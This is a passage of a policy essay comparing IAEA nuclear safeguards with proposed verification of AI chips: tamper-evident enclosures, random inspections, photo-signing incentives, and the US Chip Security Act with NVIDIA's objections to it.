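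The history is similar elsewhere. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, and outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities*. In Iran, inspectors had returned by November 2025 to many of the sites that were not hit in that June's military attacks, but they still lacked full access (IAEA, 2025). Tamper evidence works much better against a government that wants to appear compliant than against one that is prepared to break with the inspectors openly.

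AI chips would also leave inspectors and governments much less time to respond. When the IAEA assesses how quickly a country could obtain material for a weapon, its shortest category is two years or less. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips could reach the draft AI treaty's limit in about 28 hours. In a three-week gap like the one the agency was prepared to tolerate in Iran, the data centre could perform 18 times that many operations. Electronic seals could alert inspectors within minutes, but inspectors would still have to travel and governments would still have to decide what to do.

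### From 1,376 cameras to millions of chips

The IAEA usually owns the cameras, and its staff install and service them, though national authorities help supply and maintain joint-use equipment. Even while Iran withheld the recordings, inspectors serviced the equipment every three months. An AI chip, by contrast, belongs to the operator, whose technicians may handle it at any time. An honest technician replacing a faulty part has to do much of what an attacker would do to reach a key.

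A camera is also separate from the equipment it records, so if it fails, the reactor keeps running and the inspectors have a gap in their pictures. An enclosure around an AI chip surrounds the operator's most valuable equipment, so a fault in the enclosure's cooling or tamper response can stop the operator's work.

A regulator also could not inspect every sealed server as thoroughly as the IAEA inspects its cameras, because there would be too many servers. At eight GPUs per server, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 servers, almost as many as the agency has cameras worldwide. If each server had one seal, the 26,000 seals that the agency verified in 2023 would cover 208,000 GPUs, about 5% of NVIDIA's estimated shipments of data-centre GPUs that year.

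### Sealed enclosures for AI chips

Petrie and Aarne compare several designs for flexHEG's sealed enclosures, each of which could hold one AI chip or a group of chips. A tamper-evident enclosure would probably be simpler than a self-disabling one and faster to develop, since it needs neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip. They suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring. They concede that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but say it would be hard to do so on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

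*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible and estimates that they would take one to five years. It adds that the chips would detect violators but not prevent tampering, so they need to be backed by enforcement.

A self-disabling enclosure needs sensors that work when someone has cut the power. An intermediate design uses the enclosure wall as the physically unclonable function from which the chip derives its key. Damage to the wall would change its electrical properties, so the chip could no longer produce valid signatures. This design needs no battery, but it might not stop the chip from computing. Regenerating the key may also take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

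Heat makes all of these designs harder. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, whereas an IAEA camera uses so little power that it can run on batteries. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and every opening gives an attacker a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that transfers its heat to the wall.

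Repair favours small enclosures. Suppose 5% of chips fail each year. The probability that an enclosure with m chips contains at least one failed chip after a year is

1 − 0.95^m

The chance that at least one chip fails within a year is 34% for a server with eight chips and 98% for a rack with 72. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, so they suggest building in spare chips. At the same failure rate, about 13 of the 72 chips would fail within four years, so a rack would need many expensive spares. Some systems also work poorly after a chip fails, because their network routes data through it. A small enclosure is less likely to contain a failed chip, but it has to fit closely around each type of chip, which makes it slower to design. A large one could follow the standard dimensions of a rack, but an attacker who broke into it would get many chips at once.

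Enclosures can also give false alarms. Smartt and Gastelum warn that ordinary work in an industrial plant can scratch or break tamper-indicating surfaces. An inspector can ask how a scratch happened, but a false alarm destroys a self-disabling chip. To lose no more than about 1% of its chips this way over four years, an operator would need each enclosure to average less than one false alarm in 400 years. Sensors that detect sudden changes in temperature would have to meet this rate next to a chip whose heat output rises and falls with its workload.

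Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances ($300 to $600 on a $30,000 H100), 5% if regulations required it ($1,500) and 20% with support at the highest level ($6,000). An enclosure that met all the requirements might cost more than buyers would tolerate.

Petrie and Aarne, writing in April 2025, think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. Only four products then had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, all made by IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne could not estimate the cost of defeating each additional enclosure. That is the cost that matters most for AI chips, because a large hidden training run needs thousands of them.

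Tamper-evident enclosures seem the better choice for early agreements, because inspectors can compensate for some of their weaknesses and a mistake does not destroy the chip. They would not be enough for an agreement that has to hold after one side openly withdraws. That would require a self-disabling design or another lock that keeps working without the holder's cooperation.

### Devices that belong to the inspectors

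An inspectorate could follow the nuclear model more closely and put its own devices around the operator's chips. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors such as power meters. Both sides would vet the devices beforehand. Designers could optimise the devices for security because they would not need to be fast enough to train AI models. They could also fit some versions to existing chips that have poor security.

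This would also reduce the number of devices. If one device could monitor a rack of 72 GPUs, inspectors at a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have about 139 devices to look after instead of 10,000. The IAEA's safeguards equipment, some 55,600 items, cost over €259 million in total. That is roughly the price of the GPUs in that one data centre, so a well-funded inspectorate could probably afford its own instruments.

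Most of these instruments are not ready. Baker and colleagues say that suitable taps, sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and methods to analyse the data still need research or development. They expect both on-chip and off-chip methods to remain possible to circumvent until that work has made substantial progress. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could start sooner, though their effectiveness is unclear.

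Ordinary seals and cameras, which are already available, could protect the mechanisms built into the chips. Operators have cameras in their data centres, but an inspectorate would need cameras under its own control, for the same reason the IAEA does. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes per server, so a camera that took a picture every ten minutes would record the attacker at least once, though the picture might not show whether the person was extracting a key or replacing a fan.

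An IAEA procedure could help with this. It lets national authorities and plant operators attach and detach some electronic seals themselves. The seals record each change, and inspectors compare the record with what the operator has declared. A data centre could likewise open a rack for repairs at any time, as long as it reported the repair and the parts involved. The operator would have to explain any opening without a matching report. If inspectors sealed whole racks or rooms, the operator could replace chips without breaking an enclosure around each one. But the operator could also use a declared repair as cover for an attack, so inspectors would have to examine some of the repaired servers.

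Operators may distrust these devices as much as inspectors distrust the operators' chips. Iran suspected that the cameras at Karaj had helped saboteurs, and an AI company would have reason to fear that a network tap could leak its models. Power meters and cameras that show only the outside of the racks reveal less but also provide less evidence about the computation.

### Inspections at random

NDTV notes that the IAEA's agreements allow surprise visits, and that cameras and seals monitor plants between visits. In its 2025 report, the IAEA calls greater use of advanced technology and better randomisation "key" to effective and efficient inspections. CSET would mainly send inspectors to follow up suspicious results from location checks. Random visits can also catch an operator whose reports all look normal.

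They make the most of imperfect seals. If an operator has opened a fraction f of his servers, a seal reveals an opening with probability d, and the inspector checks n servers at random, the chance that she finds at least one opened server is about

1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

An operator who declared 12,000 chips but used 4,000 of them for a concealed purpose would have to open 500 of his 1,500 servers to extract those chips' keys. Even if a seal reveals only half of all openings, an inspector who checks 20 servers has a 97% chance of catching the operator.

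An operator who diverts 100 of 10,000 GPUs opens only 13 of 1,250 servers. With the same seals, an inspector who checks 20 servers at random has a 10% chance of catching him, and would need to check just over 500 to reach 95%. But the operator cannot easily remove the evidence. If inspectors return every month and check another random 20, their chance of catching him within a year rises to about 71%, assuming that each check is independent. He needs only 116 days, so they would probably find out after he had finished, and whether that deters him depends on the penalty.

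If each data centre needed 240 checks a year, an inspectorate that verified as many seals as the IAEA did in 2023 could cover 108 data centres. Inspectors would need to arrive without warning to check current work, because an operator could stop a hidden training run while they waited at the gate. They could give some warning before checking seals, because a well-made seal takes much longer to replace convincingly and an operator who kept them waiting for days would have to explain the delay.

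## Who gains from a signing device, who pays and who resists

Nuclear inspectors can put a sealed camera in a foreign plant because that country's government has agreed to let them. Photographers and most buyers of AI chips have made no such agreement. They will use a signing device if it gives them something they want, or if somebody can make them use it.

### Photographers pay and readers benefit

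In December 2026, three years after the first Leica with built-in C2PA signing came out, photographers could choose among 17 cameras with a working signing service, from Leica, Sony and Canon. The latest phones from Google and Apple can sign too. These devices are still a small share of the cameras and phones in use, and several sign only if the owner pays or switches the feature on.

Sony charges $24.99 a year for signing, so a freelancer who sells pictures at $100 each recovers the fee if signing wins her one extra sale every four years. The larger obstacle is that a picture desk has little reason to prefer her signed pictures while it accepts unsigned ones from nearly everybody else and has to check those by other means. The signature is most useful to readers deciding whether to believe the picture, but they pay nothing for it and usually never see it.

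Signing also makes work for newsrooms. When an editor crops a photo, its bytes change and the camera's signature no longer matches. The editing software has to record the crop, sign the new version and keep a reference to the original, and every later program that changes the file has to do the same. One old program in the chain can lose the record.

A camera maker that offers signing risks a public failure that makers without it avoid. Nikon revoked its certificates within weeks and had still not restored the signing service a year later.

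Most people would see a signed photo on a social media platform. Platforms resize and recompress uploads, which breaks the match between picture and signature, and many also delete the attached data. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin. To preserve a photographer's record, a platform would have to check the signature, sign its own smaller copy and design a label that users understand. Photographers and news organisations would mostly get the benefit, and they are not the platform's main source of income.

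California's AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires large platforms from January 2027 to tell users when a file has a provenance record that follows a widely adopted standard, and forbids them to knowingly strip such records. Makers of cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must include a record of the device and time of capture by default, as far as technically feasible. The platform requirements should matter more at first, because photographers can already buy cameras that sign, but few places let readers see the result.

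### Why a missing signature proves so little

Suppose 5% of the pictures an editor receives are fakes, and none of the fakes has a valid signature. Let a be the share of genuine photos that reach her with their signatures intact. The probability that an unsigned picture is a fake is then

0.05 / ( 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − a) )

Suppose 5% of photos are fake and none of the fakes are signed. If 2% of genuine photos arrive signed, the probability that an unsigned photo is fake is 5.1%, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If 90% arrive signed, the probability rises to 34%. But if photographers sign 90% of genuine photos and platforms strip the record from four out of five of those, only 18% arrive signed and the probability falls to 6%.

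A valid signature is useful evidence about the picture it is attached to, even if nobody else signs. A news agency can therefore benefit from giving its staff signing cameras long before most of the public has them. Adobe hopes that people will come to suspect unsigned images, but that depends on nearly everyone signing and nearly every platform keeping the record.

If that hope came true, it would also hurt some honest people. If someone films a police beating with an eight-year-old phone, her video won't have a signature. The more common signatures become, the easier it is for the police to dismiss her video.

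### Witnesses who need to stay anonymous

Some photographers have good reasons not to sign. If a camera uses one certificate for all its pictures, police can connect a named photographer to her anonymous pictures of a protest. If signing requires a paid licence, the maker may also know which customer activated which camera, and a government can demand that information. The time and coordinates in the record can also reveal where she was.

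The Pixel avoids the first problem by using a separate key for each picture, provided nobody records which phone received which certificate. A photographer can also leave signing off, but then she gives up the evidence in the situations where officials are most likely to call her pictures fake.

Platforms sometimes have a good reason to strip attached data from photos. Deleting everything removes the coordinates of a user's home along with the signature, and most users would rather lose the signature than publish their address.

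Anonymity matters much less for AI chips than for cameras. A regulator has to identify each chip, and the owner is usually a company already named on the maker's invoices. Owners worry more about trade secrets and about who could interfere with their chips.

### Voluntary reports come from honest owners

A photographer signs her pictures because she wants people to believe her, and an editor can judge a signed picture even if forgers don't sign theirs. A chip regulator, however, is looking for the owners who decline to sign.

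Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips and enroll none of them in a voluntary reporting scheme. If honest owners enroll 90% of the other 99,000 chips, 10,900 chips remain unenrolled, and about 9% of those are diverted. If honest owners enroll 99%, only 1,990 remain unenrolled, and about half of those are diverted. As with unsigned photos, a missing report is informative only when almost every honest owner takes part, and honest owners have little reason to go to the trouble for someone else's investigation.

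The maker also has little incentive to look for smuggled chips, even if it disapproves of smuggling. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an American advocacy group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, points out that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024.

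Regulators of AI chips have a large advantage over anyone trying to spread signing cameras. Making photo signatures universal would mean reaching every maker of cameras and phones, as well as the editing software, the platforms and the readers. A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, with NVIDIA far ahead of the rest, so a government that can compel them can put a mechanism on nearly every new chip. It can also penalise owners whose chips don't report.

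### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is close to passing such a mandate, though only for location. Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its seven original cosponsors included the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Huizenga also drafted a version for that year's defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025). In June 2026 he offered his most recent full text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), as an amendment to the House defence bill.

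Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, which includes every country under an American arms embargo. The Secretary can choose from four kinds:

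- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements, by an American company or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

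The second kind, which the bill calls an attestation, is a statement from a company rather than one signed by a chip. The company makes it after certifying that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An exporter could therefore comply with the Chip Security Act without using any on-chip mechanism. Requirements may also differ by region and company, so Commerce could ask for pings where smuggling is common and accept paperwork elsewhere.

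The dates in the table assume that the president signs the defence bill on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the June text | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, and a mechanism for exported chips | One year after enactment | End of 2027 |
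| First assessment of possible improvements | Two years after enactment | End of 2028 |
| Improved mechanisms, if Commerce chooses to require them | Two years after that assessment | End of 2030 |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the March committee version of the bill with the original from May 2025. The original gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism, half the time the March version allows, and the assessment of improvements was due after one year instead of two. It also obliged Commerce to require suitable improvements, which the March version only permits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

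The June text is weaker than the March one in two further ways. The March version required Commerce to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, but the June version says only that the rule "may include" this. The March version also required the mechanisms to work to the maximum extent practicable, whereas the June version requires them to be consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's report. If that report were cautious in July 2027, the rule in December would be too.

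The improved mechanisms would arrive too late for chips exported in early 2027, which by the end of 2030 would be almost four years old and of little use for frontier development. The first requirement also covers only techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which favours inspections and software pings over anything in the hardware.

Rehman also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, so an owner who knows the date can move the evidence. Commerce could still write surprise audits into its rules.

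A little-noticed provision requires Commerce to estimate, in its assessments, what it would cost to tamper with a mechanism "at-scale". A government estimate for thousands of chips would supply the figure that Petrie and Aarne could not give for sealed enclosures, and would help people decide how far to rely on the chips' reports.

### Costs and exclusions

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would require the export bureau, BIS, to hire ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 each a year, a total of $12 million through 2031. Ten people can write rules and process licences, but they can't inspect data centres around the world, so companies would do most of the checking.

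The Budget Office also expects private companies' costs to stay below $214 million a year, but this covers only the duty to answer BIS's questions, for companies that don't need an export licence. It leaves out the mechanisms themselves because, under the rules for such estimates, conditions attached to a licence don't count as a mandate. The best published figure for the mechanisms is still the think tank IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million for a ping system, which excludes inspections and lost sales.

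The June text lists things it does not direct the Secretary to do, such as require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. The requirements don't apply to chips inside the United States, chips that aren't for data centres or factories that only manufacture other companies' designs.

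They don't apply to central processors either. This makes sense for a bill about smuggled GPUs, but TEE.fail used keys from central processors to make false GPU attestations look valid. If Commerce accepted a location report that depended on such an attestation, the weakest part of the evidence could come from a component the law doesn't cover.

Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if it first found that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security and that its other powers cannot deal with foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. The waiver shows the limit of a mandate on a few American designers. If Chinese chips became good and plentiful enough, buyers could avoid the mechanism by switching to them.

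The bill would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, though it would not make the chip report what it is computing. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because a later treaty on AI could use it. The record would be a poor basis for a treaty because it would leave out every chip in the United States, but it would be a start on tracking the chips that are hardest to find.

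### Backdoors and kill switches

NVIDIA objected publicly in August 2025, while Congress was considering the bill, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. NVIDIA argued that building either into its chips would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave American law enforcement a way to read private messages. The government abandoned the chip after security experts and privacy advocates protested.

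Customers had already shown NVIDIA that suspicion alone could damage its business. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to be legal to sell in China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. China has an obvious interest in keeping American chips untracked, but its buyers also can't inspect NVIDIA's closed hardware.

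The Action Fund replies that a ping fits none of the three descriptions. The software could be open to inspection and would use NVIDIA's existing attestation channels. It would only confirm the chip's location to within about 50 miles, and could not read the owner's data or slow the chip. The owner would control the software, and NVIDIA itself has written that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

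Supporters have the better argument on pings. A signed reply to a random number reveals very little, and NVIDIA already collects power, temperature and other data from customers who install its monitoring software. NVIDIA's objection applies much better to offline licensing and the proposed off-switches, because those mechanisms do stop chips.

But two of the Action Fund's replies, which it wrote about a 2025 draft, overstate the Act's protections. It says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and backdoors, but the sentence it quotes only says that the Act may not be read as requiring them. The June text adds that it doesn't limit Commerce's powers under other laws. The Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but under the June text, Commerce may demand the data to maintain its record.

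Owners also have reason to wonder whether stricter rules will follow. Foster, who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that he plans to introduce a stricter one in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Congress would have to pass that bill separately and may never do so. Still, a buyer in Jakarta who is told that American chips will never have an off-switch may doubt it, because a sponsor of the first bill is proposing something close to one.

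### What NVIDIA told Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a letter that the Action Fund discusses, trade associations argued that the technology needed validation "at a global deployment scale" first. They also objected that many data centres aren't connected to outside networks, so a chip there couldn't answer a ping.

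In November, Foster gave a different account of NVIDIA's private view. According to Newsroom America, he said that the company's representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and had said something like "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account. Foster supports the bill and was recalling a conversation, and the published summary is second-hand.

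His account is nevertheless plausible. The Action Fund quotes an earlier statement by NVIDIA that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100s. An offline data centre could use the bill's other options, such as audits. Calling a basic ping system "infeasible" therefore looks hard to defend.

"Untested" is a fairer description. The software can be written, but without tests we don't know how many chips that are where they should be would fail a strict time limit in Southeast Asia, or how often a well-funded smuggler would beat a loose one. The Action Fund complains that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason for delay. Commerce could break this cycle by starting with one region and one group of buyers, which the June text allows.

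The two sides also disagree about exports. The Action Fund quotes the Information Technology Industry Council's warning that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive. A ping system would add less than $10 to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands, so its price won't drive buyers away, though distrust might. Supporters expect tracking to help exports, because a government that can find diverted chips can approve more sales with less risk. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), raised the prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The June version only asks Commerce to recommend possible relaxations.

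An exporter thus faces a new duty and may get no reward for it. A firm promise, such as faster licences for chips that answer pings, would give honest buyers a reason to ask for the mechanism, just as a picture desk's preference for signed photos would give photographers a reason to want signing cameras.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026. The Ripon Advance reports a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters of AI chips needed confidence that the chips would not reach the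 Chinese military.

Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. China objected in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American Compass, a conservative think tank, publicised a letter asking congressional leaders to keep all three measures in the final bill.

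In November, a national-security scandal involving NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the measures new momentum. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. At a hearing also on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were bringing computers with NVIDIA chips into China.

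Congress was expected to publish the final text within days, and its terms may still differ from those of the June text. Faisal says the Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring. That description is consistent with the June text but leaves open how strict the rule would be.

In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century. With Scott's approval, 65% now looks low for the chip measures, though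 NVIDIA got a related measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the bill a year earlier.

### NVIDIA's own requirement

On 30 November, a day before Huang was due to answer questions from two House committees, NVIDIA announced that it would require foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool. NVIDIA had previously warned against building controls into chips, but the tool is consistent with its objection to kill switches because it can't stop a chip. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the industry association's claim that tracking may be infeasible.

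The requirement improves on the optional version mainly by covering customers who would not have volunteered. Fleet Intelligence doesn't show who is renting a chip, but NVIDIA addresses this separately by applying the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide. It also supports legislation to give those rules a firmer legal basis, and is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who must report to the board as well as to Huang.

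A smuggler can avoid a requirement on cloud companies by buying as another kind of customer. The Indian company that reportedly passed AI chips on to Russia was a pharmaceutical company, so the requirement would not have covered it. It also would not cover a reseller that says it is buying servers for a bank. The Chip Security Act would apply to the exported chip regardless of who bought it, which is a strong argument for a law even if NVIDIA carries out its own programme in good faith.

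A law would also outlast the present scandal, whereas NVIDIA can drop a company policy when attention moves elsewhere. It might be tempted to, because a competitor with no such policy could attract customers who dislike it. A rule for all American chip designers would remove that temptation.

### Customers who want attestation for themselves

Some buyers want chips to sign reports for reasons unrelated to smuggling. A hospital that sends patients' records to an AI model in a rented data centre wants evidence that the cloud company can't read them. WhatsApp, with its private AI, and Apple, with its private cloud, promise ordinary users the same protection. NVIDIA markets its chips' attestation for this purpose, and major cloud providers use it to check that workloads are intact, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

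Here the party that benefits also pays. The hospital is willing to pay more for a service that can prove what software it runs, and the cloud company gains a customer by offering one. Both have reason to take part without a regulator requiring it. Meta paid for the WhatsApp audit voluntarily because the product would have been worth little without users' trust.

Commercial demand could also spread the cost over more chips. Suppose it takes $200 million to develop an attestation system that works across thousands of GPUs and survives cheap physical attacks. That adds $50 per chip if the maker builds it into 4 million chips, roughly NVIDIA's data-centre shipments in 2023, but $2,000 per chip if only 100,000 chips under a treaty have it. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept at most $1,500 per H100 even if regulations required the system, so the chips would sell easily with $50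 added but might not sell at all with $2,000 added.

Private customers would pay for much of what a regulator needs, including complete measurements, reproducible software and attestation that covers many GPUs at once. They would pay less for protection against the data centre operator, because most of them trust it not to attack its own servers. Developers of expensive AI models may be an exception. A developer that places its model in a foreign data centre risks having someone extract it from the hardware. The model may have cost billions to make, so the developer has its own reason to want sealed enclosures, and enough money to pay for them.

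Nobody outside government has much reason to buy a chip that counts its own operations for a regulator or proves that it did no undeclared work. Better privacy could make the regulator's task harder. A cloud company can now look for signs of a large training run in its customers' activity, but confidential computing hides their code and data from the company. The developer would then have to agree to run reporting software inside the protected area, and one with something to hide would refuse unless the law or its cloud contract required it.
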